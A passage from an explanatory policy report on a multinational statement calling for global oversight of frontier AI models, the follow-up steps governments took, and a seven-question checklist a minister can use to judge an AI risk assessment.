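The second request matters most to countries that can't test models themselves. If governments carried it out, Kenya could learn about an incident in Australia without waiting for news reports, and would have somewhere to ask what the incident means.

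The statement is weaker than it sounds in several places. A company can't make testing legally mandatory for itself, and no signatory promises to pass a law requiring it. The leaders don't say which thresholds they mean, who would verify anything or who would pay. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and doesn't create a UN agency.

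Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to InfoCom, Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open to avoid losing countries that distrust the UN. He hopes the United States and China will join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. This approach resembles the advice from the Canadian workshop's organisers to prepare agreements that the AI powers could join later.

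Much has happened since, though it is hard to show that the statement caused any of it:

- UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement on the day it appeared.
- Australia's November plans include independent evaluation and incident reporting, as the statement asks, but the government links them to the Medicare breach and the parliamentary committee.
- Britain said it would consider a law on reporting serious AI incidents. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation on testing and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
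- France started its own initiative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports.

None of these steps creates the proposed institution. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but also as a possible sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 is the next obvious opportunity, and Støre has already asked for the G20 to become more involved.

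In terms of the earlier example, the signatories haven't yet spent their $1 million. Signing requires almost no sacrifice, so it reveals little about what a country would do when one is needed. Better evidence would be money for shared testing, or a common rule that closes all 20 markets to a model whose developer refuses independent evaluation. Such a rule would put far more pressure on a developer than Australia could alone.

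### A checklist for a finished assessment

A minister who receives a finished assessment of AI risks can judge much of its quality without any technical knowledge, by asking seven questions.

1. **Are the threats defined?** Two officials who read the same definition should agree on whether a given event counts. "Loss of control" fails this test unless the assessors describe what the system does and how much harm follows.
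2. **Is there a stated horizon?** The period should be the same for every risk in the ranking, and likelihood and harm should both refer to it.
3. **Who was on the panel, and who paid?** The assessors should explain how they recruited the experts and how many declined. They should also disclose what the sponsor sells or campaigns for.
4. **Is evidence separate from opinion?** A reader should be able to tell whether a claim rests on a test, a past incident or someone's judgement, and whether several sources all go back to the same test.
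5. **Does the assessment record disagreement?** An average needs the spread of answers beside it, together with the best argument from those who disagreed.
6. **Does each risk have a named owner?** This should be an official with a budget and a date for reporting back. A list of "relevant agencies" usually means that each expects another to act.
7. **What would trigger a revision?** A fixed date is not enough. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. Good triggers are specific events, such as an open-weight model breaking into a copy of a hospital network or a supplier withdrawing a model. The agency's own annual threat report in October 2026 included the unintended actions of AI agents, a threat that it said had emerged "in recent weeks", according to The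 Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.
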